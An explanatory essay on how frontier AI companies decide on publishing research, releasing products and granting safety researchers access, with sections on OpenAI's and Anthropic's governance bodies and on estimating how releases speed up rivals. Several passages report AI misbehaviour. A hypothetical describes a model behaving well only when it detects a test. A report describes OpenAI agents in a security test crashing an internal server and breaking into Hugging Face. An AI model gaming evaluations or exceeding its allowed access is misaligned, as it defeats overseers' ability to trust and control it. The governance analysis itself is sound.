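# How AI companies decide what to publish, what to release, and which safety researchers get access to their models

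## The three decisions and the case for a procedure

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They publish research, sell products that run on their models, and receive requests from outside scientists who want to examine the models for dangers. They therefore regularly face three decisions about sharing: whether to publish a research advance, whether to release a product, and which outside safety researchers may study a model, and how deeply.

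A company that shares too much can give a method to a rival or a tool to a criminal, but if it shares too little, it can keep something useful from the public or leave a fault in place that an outsider would have found. It can weigh these risks separately each time, in whichever meeting the question comes up, or it can agree in advance on a procedure that sets out who raises the question, what facts people gather, who decides and what they write down.

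### From training run to public release

A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers run text, code and images through it, and an automatic process shifts the weights a little each time so that the model predicts the material better. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and the engineers save copies along the way, called *checkpoints*. A later phase makes the model usable by the public. Human graders or other models score its answers, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many models also learn to write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Companies often hide this text or show the public only a summary, since a rival could train a model on the full version.

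Employees usually get the model first. Some use it to write code or run experiments, while others test it for dangerous abilities. This use inside the company that built the model is called *internal deployment*. It matters because a model can speed up the company's research, or do damage, before any customer uses it. Experts were lukewarm in 2023 about treating internal deployment as seriously as a public launch. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 50 statements about good practice to 92 specialists in companies, universities and civil society, and got 51 replies. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the statement that companies should treat internal deployments much like external ones averaged 1.0, while the statement that they should assess risks before deployment averaged 1.9.

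Companies often use a *staged release*, making a model or a result available to more people, or in fuller form, at each step. A model might go first to a few trusted testers, then to paying customers, then to everyone. Most leading companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Some developers publish the weights, after which anyone can run and alter the model and nobody can withdraw it.

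Outsiders normally see the finished product, the launch announcement and a system card, which describes the company's tests. They may also see a *safety framework*, which is a company's published policy on which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards, and a *risk report*, which is the company's written argument about how dangerous its models are and why it considers the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, is a safety framework with sections on risk reports, what the company may redact from them, and how it selects external reviewers. The policy is voluntary, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced version 3.0. Outsiders rarely see the checkpoints, the models the company never releases, the full chains of thought or the staff arguments before a launch, and the company has usually made most of the important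 choices by the time the public hears of a model.

### Karnofsky's proposal

*What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) is an early, short statement of the idea that companies should settle beforehand how they make such choices. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, posted the essay on his blog Cold Takes on 20 February 2023. He recommended that AI companies set up processes for particularly hard decisions and practice using them. His examples were the three questions above: whether to publish the latest breakthrough, whether to release a product that might lead to more hype and acceleration, and which safety researchers should get access to models, and how much. He said the processes should consider the effect on the whole world as well as on the company's bottom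 line, and suggested using advisory boards and internal task forces.

He wrote little else on the subject. He did not say who should sit on an advisory board, whether it could block anything, or how anyone would know that it worked. He wrote that he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort at each measure in the essay, but he chose not to, so readers cannot check his claim.

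Karnofsky cared about practice because he expected that AI companies might one day have to act against their commercial incentives, for example by holding back a very profitable model because it was dangerous. A company that has never turned down a small launch for the world's sake is poorly prepared to turn down a very large one. Deciding about papers and demos gives its leaders practice while mistakes still do little harm. They can get more from a *tabletop exercise*, in which the real decision-makers talk through an invented case against the clock. Karnofsky returned to the theme in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer lying on the table*. He said that early work on AI risk had consisted of raising awareness or practising the right kind of habits, and gave as an example the fuss over withholding the weights of GPT-2, an early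 OpenAI language model that he now thought hardly worth worrying about. By 2025 he believed that the stakes had grown and that models might soon give real help with chemical and biological weapons, which suggests that the time for low-stakes practice is partly over.

In his product question, *hype* means public and investor excitement about AI that draws in money, talent and competitors, and *acceleration* means bringing forward the date at which the company or its rivals develop more powerful AI. Karnofsky thought both were probably harmful, though he called this a best guess, and others dispute it. His proposal doesn't depend on that view, because someone who thinks faster progress does more good than harm still has reason to want a company to ask what a launch will do to the world. He also accepted that a careful company has to succeed at fundraising, recruiting and building cutting-edge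 systems, and he compared its position to walking a tightrope.

Karnofsky disclosed a personal stake in the companies he was advising. His wife is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and footnotes to the Cold Takes essay state that she worked at Anthropic, had earlier worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. He sat on OpenAI's board for four years. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, which had not announced the hire when Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported it in *Fortune*, and much of his work there has gone into the Responsible Scaling Policy. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours, an organisation whose largest donor is the foundation Karnofsky used to lead, put the family's stake in the tens and conceivably the hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry about bias totally legitimate and said that people should not simply trust him. The advisory boards and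 task forces in his proposal leave the final decision with the company, and someone with no equity in AI companies might have started by asking whether the company should be the one to decide.

Parts of the idea had support well beyond Karnofsky. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% of respondents agreed that companies should review research internally for potential harms before publishing it, with a mean of 1.7. Staged deployment averaged 1.3. Avoiding hype when releasing new models averaged 1.2, as did giving independent researchers access to deployed models, which is a weaker demand than access before launch. When asked what the list had left out, two respondents proposed some kind of internal review board. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording raised agreement. People can easily favour review in general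 but resist a review that delays their own paper. The survey also asked for opinions and did not examine results, so it cannot show whether such reviews work.

### Why the three questions belong together

Three invented cases show what the decisions look like from the inside.

Nine days before a conference deadline, researchers at a company find a way to train a model to the same quality with 30 per cent less computing. Publishing the method would help university groups with small budgets and let other experts check the result. It would also let every rival get about 1.4 times as much training out of the chips it already owns (1 divided by 0.7). The finding is an *information hazard*, which is true information whose spread could cause harm, here mainly by helping others build more powerful AI. *Publication review* is the internal check that such a result must pass before it leaves the company.

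Another company has an assistant that can keep a small firm's accounts for a month without help. The sales team has a striking video ready, and a competitor has announced a launch for Tuesday. Customers would save money, and the public would learn what AI can now do. The video would also draw investors and engineers into the field, some of them to companies with weaker safeguards.

In the access case, a university researcher suspects that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Six weeks before launch, she asks for full chains of thought and three earlier checkpoints. She might find a fault that the company's staff have missed. But the same material would help a competitor imitate the model, and it might be easier to steal from a university laptop than from the company's servers. She would be an *external evaluator*, which usually means an organisation outside the company that tests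 its models or reviews its safety claims. The company could offer her anything from a customer account to *employee-level access*, roughly equal to what its own risk assessment staff have. It could also bring her inside for a period as an *embedded evaluator* with access to internal systems. Its contract with her might include a *redaction right*, which lets the company remove certain information from her report.

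In all three decisions, the same property creates both the value and the danger. If students can follow a method, so can rivals, and the checkpoints that would expose a hidden fault would also help someone copy the model. Goodwill doesn't remove this conflict, so someone has to weigh the benefit against the danger.

Companies also make these decisions under pressure, with deadlines close and money at stake. The Cold Takes essay describes the worst case, in which shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a dangerous product, and employees and investors would want to know what had happened to the value of their shares. A company has a financial reason to release a product, but it also has a reason to refuse outside researchers access, because their findings can delay a launch or embarrass the company. Papers create pressure in both directions, since researchers want credit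 and the business may want to keep a trade secret. A procedure that could only delay or block decisions would therefore suit the accounting assistant but do harm in the case of the university researcher. Karnofsky offered a useful check, which is to ask, when a company presents a decision as good for humanity, whether a plain wish to commercialise successfully could justify the same decision. That wish could justify withholding a valuable training method as easily as launching a product.

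The decisions are also hard to undo, to different degrees. Nobody can unpublish a paper. A company can switch off a product on its own servers, but a competitor that raised money because of the launch will keep it. For papers and products, waiting is usually safer because the company can still go ahead later, though it loses credit or customers if someone else moves first. With access, waiting can be the irreversible choice, because a researcher who gets her checkpoints only after launch will report her findings too late to change what the company released.

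### What a procedure adds and what it costs

The most obvious benefit of a procedure is consistency. Without agreed steps, a company may publish one paper and withhold a similar one because different managers made the decision. Worse, the three decisions can conflict. For example, a company may keep a technique secret for fear of speeding up its rivals, and in the same week give a demonstration that shows them the technique is possible.

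A procedure can also save time, even though it adds steps. In the case with nine days to the deadline, a company without a named reviewer and a standard set of questions may spend the first week finding out who has the authority to decide, rather than working on the substance. A written record of what people expected also lets someone compare the forecast with events a year later, and it means that whoever wants to reverse a decision has to explain what has changed.

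Protection for people who object is the benefit of a procedure that case-by-case judgement is least able to provide. An engineer who objects to a launch alone is arguing against colleagues whose shares depend on it. If the procedure requires someone to set out the case against every major launch, objecting becomes part of that person's job, and they would have to explain staying silent.

The obvious drawback is delay, which may harm others besides the company. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was loosening its own policy because less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not. This argument deserves weight, since some competitors plainly would carry on. Karnofsky advocated the change, but by his own check the argument needs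 support from evidence about what rivals would really do, because a company that only wanted to keep selling would say the same.

People also learn how to get through a procedure. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, finding that a model had reached a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI recounts that Anthropic came to see that this gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds reached, which could leave a misleading picture of the risk. The same can happen on a small scale. If the word "hazardous" on a form means a three-month wait, authors will learn to describe their work as routine, and reviewers will tick boxes based on descriptions that are no longer informative. A company can weaken that incentive by keeping the first assessment separate from the penalty, or by having someone other than the author write the assessment.

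False assurance harms people outside the company. The same revision dropped many earlier commitments, including, according to the critical blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. People who had treated the policy as a guarantee had relied on a document that the company could rewrite. Karnofsky had warned 80,000 Hours listeners the year before that anyone who trusts an AI company because of a single governance mechanism or an "ironclad commitment" will be disappointed. The warning is fair, but Karnofsky helped to design such policies, and his warning shifts part of the burden onto readers who took the text at face value.

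A procedure is less prone to this failure than a promise because it sets how people will decide but leaves the decision open. Karnofsky made a similar distinction in 2023, when he wrote that commitments should generally be non-binding because nobody can foresee the future in enough detail. In the interview he favoured publishing a first version and revising it, provided that the company tells its board, openly acknowledges the change and gives a good reason. A company that works this way can quickly fix a bad rule or drop an inconvenient one, and outsiders can tell which it has done only if they can see its reasons.

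## Who proposes, who advises and who can refuse

A company that wants to record its reasons for a decision has to settle whose reasons to record. In the case of the training method and the nine-day deadline, the researchers propose publication, someone who did not write the paper should check what rivals would gain from the method, and someone has to approve or refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic also have bodies above management that can, in some circumstances, overturn or withhold approval. If a company doesn't assign these roles before a case arrives, they tend to go to whoever most wants a particular answer.

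OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes how the company decides whether to release a model. Staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of employees. SAG either judges whether the model is capable enough to need special safeguards or asks for deeper tests. If the model needs those safeguards, staff write a second report on how it could cause severe harm, which protections exist, how well each one works and how much risk remains. SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections inadequate and propose other conditions. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk, although the board can reverse that decision.

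### Choices in assigning the decision

When one person decides, everyone knows whom to persuade beforehand and whom to hold responsible afterwards. A committee brings in more kinds of knowledge and is harder to pressure in private, but each member may assume that someone else has checked the difficult part. At OpenAI, which combines the two, a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) with varied expertise gives advice, its chair settles what the group cannot, and one executive decides. The weak point is appointments, because the CEO or the CEO's designee picks SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so leadership can remove an inconvenient adviser by not renewing their term.

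Under the framework, SAG also has no power to "filibuster", and leadership may decide without it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which compares the safety practices of AI companies, urges OpenAI to end leadership's ability to override the group. The argument for a veto is that a CEO is most likely to ignore advice when a launch is worth the most money, which may also be when the advice matters most. The argument against it is that a reviewer who can block a launch loses little by blocking a good one, and a CEO who faces a veto will take more care to appoint agreeable people. A veto also does harm in access cases, where it would let any nervous lawyer turn the university researcher away.

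A sensible middle course lets the CEO override the advisers but makes it uncomfortable. The CEO must explain the decision in writing, and the launch waits until the board's safety committee has read both the advice and the reply. OpenAI does part of this by documenting SAG's reasoning and letting employees request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. But its framework doesn't require the CEO to tell the board about an override, so the board's committee, which can demand reports, may not know to ask for one.

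It also matters whom safety reviewers report to. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety, as the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reported in *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launches. He has a point, since a reviewer who first sees a product a week before launch can do little except approve it or cause a crisis. The drawback is that one executive is now responsible for both research progress and the check on it. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026),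 in *OpenAI preparedness team*. A company can get most of the benefit Chen described by seating safety staff with the engineers while people outside the launch team sign the final assessment and set the signer's pay.

Every procedure also has a rule, written or not, for what happens when the reviewer hasn't answered in time. Papers and products should wait for an answer. An unanswered access request should go to someone more senior on a fixed date, because if it lapses, the researcher has been refused without anyone having to take responsibility for the decision.

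OpenAI adopted a strict version of the waiting rule in August 2026 for its own training and testing. Automated monitors track what the models do and alert staff to likely violations of critical security boundaries. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the teams must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop the activity to those who want to continue it, who must show that it is safe.

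The 30-minute rule followed security incidents at OpenAI that summer. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, described them in its September update. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious behaviour by its AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing on 7 July, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The 30-minute rule might not have prevented this, because the responders in June did reach a view, but it was wrong. The rule would have helped only if they had needed positive evidence that the activity was harmless.

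OpenAI's framework has a fast track for emergencies. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, the company can ask SAG to process a report urgently while the SAG chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. The idea dates from the beta version published in 2023. A company should state in advance that a rival's launch or a conference deadline doesn't qualify, because people in a hurry will treat such things as emergencies. The framework doesn't specify which employees may start the fast track. A reasonable rule would let anyone on duty stop an activity but allow only a named senior person to restart it. The question of who has this authority has become more pressing as the controls have become faster. In November 2026, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* described a "control room" at OpenAI that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

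OpenAI's framework covers model releases, but it doesn't say who decides whether to publish a research paper or grant an outside scientist's request for old checkpoints. A company that copied it would still have nobody assigned to answer two of Karnofsky's three questions. A senior scientist from outside the authors' team could decide on papers, since that person can judge how much a method would help a competitor. Almost anyone would be a better choice to decide on access than the head of the product under study, who has the most to lose from an unwelcome finding.

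### Who can stop a release today

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) holds the power to refuse. The board set it up in May 2024, with Sam Altman, the CEO, among its first members. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

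The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter) controlled by a nonprofit. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings and receives the same papers. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law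 professor, who saw a "pretty active role" for the committee in the deal.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence of the SSC's power than a clause in a framework, though neither he nor OpenAI has given enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the delays concerned anything serious.

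Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job in harder cases. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign that they have their own staff. Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting on the trial for *The Verge*, noted Kolter's estimate that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company the committee oversees. OpenAI also hasn't published the contract that defines "safety and security", so outsiders don't know which decisions need approval. OpenAI's more recent account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. The determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC, so it's still unclear how many are.

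The committee has become more independent in one respect. In September 2026 Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the state's conditions, one of which requires at least two such directors within a year. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joins the SSC and will be a non-voting observer on the company's board, so the Foundation appears to have met the condition.

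The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy and had to approve training and deployment decisions. On paper, this officer could refuse, though they were a company employee. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sit above management. The trust can elect a majority of the directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

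Under version 3.0 of the policy, GovAI explains, the board and the trust must both approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on *marginal risk*, meaning how much danger the model adds to what other companies' models already pose. This is a good trigger because it stops management from deciding alone to go ahead on the grounds that rivals would do so anyway. But GovAI describes this as an extra commitment for special cases, and an ordinary launch apparently doesn't need the trust's consent. The trust influences ordinary launches mainly through the directors it picks.

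At Google DeepMind and Meta, the decision stays with management. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a danger threshold could go on general release only if a corporate governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, accepted the written case that the model was safe. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, let a leadership team approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Both arrangements can stop a release, but neither company has an equivalent of OpenAI's nonprofit committee or Anthropic's trust, so a refusal depends on executives who also answer for the company's results.

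### Two cases in which the check failed

The best-known accounts of companies bypassing these bodies come from OpenAI's early years. Witnesses repeated them under oath in spring 2026, in a lawsuit that accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. Elon Musk, who brought the suit, co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on safety, testified that Microsoft ran GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had completed its review. This joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft was supposed to review such models before public use. Campbell didn't think the model itself had posed a great risk, but TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".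 TechCrunch counts the episode among the events that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023; he returned five days later. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, though that comparison doesn't address the release in India.

The case shows a weakness in any joint board. Microsoft had both the model and the search engine, so it could go ahead without the board's consent. A review body's refusal takes effect only if the people who run the servers won't switch on a model without that body's written approval.

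Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher, was on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In a deposition that the jury watched on video, she said she had learned of the product from screenshots on Twitter, Lopatto (2026) reported. She wasn't surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things", and she had come to think Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him. Courthouse News Service reported that she described OpenAI's original mission as deeply related to safety.

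Other testimony gave a mixed picture of Altman. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said that he had set executives against one another, but that she had wanted him to remain CEO and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called Altman a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes what Campbell and Toner said.

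A board doesn't need to approve every product, but it should hear in advance of every new model and every new kind of public product, in a few lines if nothing more seems necessary. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side called, told the court that directors oversee a nonprofit's managers rather than manage it themselves, and that choosing and evaluating the CEO is one of their most important duties, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Directors cannot evaluate a CEO's judgement about launches if they hear of them from social media. If management told the board only about launches it expected to be important, it might misjudge which ones were.

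Kolter's right to attend company board meetings and receive the papers addresses part of Toner's complaint, but it cannot help when management itself lacks the facts. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack to realise that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier failures to contain the agents. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

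### What law and agreements require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the internal governance that puts it into effect, but the law leaves the design to the company and doesn't require a committee, a veto or an independent chair.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian law and the EU's code of practice, shows how much room those rules leave. Its section on responsibility names the legal entities that must comply and refers the reader to the Preparedness Framework for who decides. Any material change goes to the SSC "for oversight", and the company must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. It must also document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would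 invalidate that justification. It would be worth requiring the same record for decisions about papers and access, so that later readers know when to reopen them.

Not For Private Gain objects that the newer document is a weaker version of the older one. It omits, for example, SAG's responsibility for determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The difference matters because breaking the newer framework can bring penalties under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework still describes OpenAI's structure before the 2025 reorganisation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

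Enforcement of SB 53 is largely untested. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that fines could run into millions of dollars if the state investigated and the allegation proved accurate, but the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, remarked on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it is honest about it. OpenAI had lobbied against the law, but by August it wanted California to adopt stricter rules. An expert told Fortune (2026) that such rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

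New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, so it will add another regulator for companies to answer to without specifying who should make the decision.

California's agreement with OpenAI is more specific than either statute, although it binds only one company. It names the committee and its chair and states that the committee can halt a release. The parties can take disputes to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. A company that wanted to make its promises credible could offer similar terms to a regulator.

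The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who will have access to some of its internal systems, and said that in doing so it was living up to the Accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that claim is plausible but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four assessors, Apollo Research, will publish two reports on its findings. This should give OpenAI's leaders and board better advice, but it does not change who can refuse a release.

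## Estimating how much a paper or product would speed up AI development

People deciding whether to publish a paper or launch a product need some idea of how much it would speed up AI development. An estimate in days, weeks or months works better than instinct. An engineer who wants to launch and a colleague who doesn't will have different instincts, but with an estimate they can see which number they disagree about. A rough estimate is usually enough to distinguish a paper that brings powerful AI forward by two days from one that brings it forward by three months, and the two call for different treatment.

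Estimators first list the ways a release could speed up progress. For each one, they ask how rivals would use what was released, how soon rivals would have had it anyway, and how much of total progress it would affect.

### How a release speeds up the field

A paper gives rivals a technique, which they will try in small training runs and, if it works, use in their next model. Their gain depends on how much of the work the technique improves. If it makes one phase of training 1.2 times as efficient, and that phase uses a tenth of the compute, a rival saves less than 2 per cent of its total training compute.

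A result can help rivals even if the company keeps the technique secret, because it shows them that it can be done. That seems to have been an important effect of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examined nine such models, including GPT-3, and ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the others, ahead of donated computing and free software tools. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but hadn't realized how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months.

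A product draws money and engineers into the field and pushes rivals to launch their own products. A rival that launches a week later had almost certainly built its product already, so the first launch mostly affects the timing of the second. The effect on research is larger if the rival responds by moving staff, merging teams or raising its budget.

Products also bring in revenue, which pays for the company's next model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion and credited much of its rise to coding and similar tasks. How much a product's revenue speeds up AI development depends partly on whether the customers would otherwise have paid a competitor, in which case the launch changes who trains the next model more than how soon someone trains it. Internal deployment can also speed up research, and the evaluation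 organisation METR tried to measure this effect inside Anthropic in 2026.

These effects overlap, so adding them up can count the same thing twice. If rivals have already learned from a product launched in March that a capability exists, they learn only how to build it from a paper published in April.

### A worked estimate for a training method

A hypothetical company finds a way to make training 1.2 times as efficient, and its rivals would find the same method in six months. Both numbers are invented. To convert the gain into time, the company needs to know how fast the field's efficiency improves in general.

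*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year as algorithms improve. Most of the researchers work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and the others work at Google DeepMind. They used scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To measure how much computing alone adds, they compared models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe stayed the same but the amount of computing varied. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms.

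The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a factor of 50, mainly because estimates of the value of extra computing differ between the three Llama families. Earlier research produced lower central estimates, so it makes sense to do the calculation with a growth rate of 3 as well as 6.

Efficiency gains multiply, so logarithms convert them into time:

months of progress = 12 × ln(gain from the method) ÷ ln(yearly growth in efficiency)

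If efficiency triples every year, the method provides about 2.0 months of progress (12 × ln 1.2 ÷ ln 3). If efficiency grows sixfold every year, it provides about 1.2 months, because the field makes the same gain sooner. The method from the nine-day deadline case, which cut computing by 30 per cent, would provide 3.9 months of progress at the slower rate and 2.4 at the faster one.

These months measure only progress in efficiency, but AI also improves because companies use more computing power. Ho and colleagues found that leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better algorithms alone could account for about 0.3 units. If slightly more than half of all progress comes from algorithms, 1.2 months of efficiency progress equals about 0.7 months, or three weeks, of total progress.

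If the company publishes, rivals gain those three weeks, but they keep the advantage only for the six months it would have taken them to find the method themselves. A rival that would have built a dangerous model during that time may now build it up to three weeks sooner. Some of the effect can last longer, because rivals can run more experiments on the same chips while they have the method early, and they keep what they discover.

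Nobody knows how much a 20 per cent increase in effective computing power would speed up research. One column of the table assumes 5 per cent, which is a guess, and the other assumes 20 per cent, as if research sped up in proportion to computing power. The lasting effect is the increase in research speed multiplied by how much earlier rivals get the method.

| Time until rivals would find the method themselves | Lasting effect if research is 5% faster | Lasting effect if research is 20% faster |
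|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5 days | 6 days |
| 4 months | 6 days | 24 days |
| 6 months | 9 days | 36 days |
| 18 months | 27 days | 108 days |

Doubling the assumed growth rate from 3 to 6 reduces the method's value by less than half, while moving from the top of the table to the bottom multiplies the lasting effect by 18. A reviewer with only an afternoon should therefore focus on estimating when rivals would develop the method independently.

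### How soon rivals would get there anyway

Rethink Priorities estimated that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, anyone else would have taken about six months to either develop a model with GPT-3's abilities or discover the scaling laws behind it. The 90 per cent range was 1 to 18 months, which suggests how uncertain such estimates remain even with hindsight and a detailed case study.

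The gap between companies is another clue. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, and inferred that the companies were probably a few months apart. For developers further behind, the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is a rough guide. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. An earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

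In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 on the index to 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took roughly a tenth as much computing as GPT-5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Moonshot could hardly have come this close with so much less computing if the most valuable methods had stayed secret for long.

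Four months may be too short, however. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Matching a test score is also easier than matching a product. DeepSeek's R1 model attracted a lot of attention in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used it for economically valuable work, unlike the open models of mid-2026.

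The delay also varies from one advance to another. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 came only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, though it did not fully catch up.

None of these figures measures how long one method stays secret. A rival can reach the same score with a different method, so a well-kept secret may last longer than the gap between models. A secret may also get out sooner if an employee takes it to a rival. Fortune (2025) reports that by December 2025 dozens of top OpenAI researchers had moved to Meta's new AI laboratory or to Thinking Machines, the company founded by Mira Murati. Four to eight months seems a reasonable first guess for a method that many people inside the company know. The reviewer can shorten that estimate if outside researchers have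 already published something similar.

### What ChatGPT did to rivals and investors

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is the best-documented case of a product that changed what rivals did. Google's leaders discussed with staff the stakes of replacing search with AI, and Bienasz, in *'It's Super Important We Get This Right'*, told readers not to expect a Google competitor right away.

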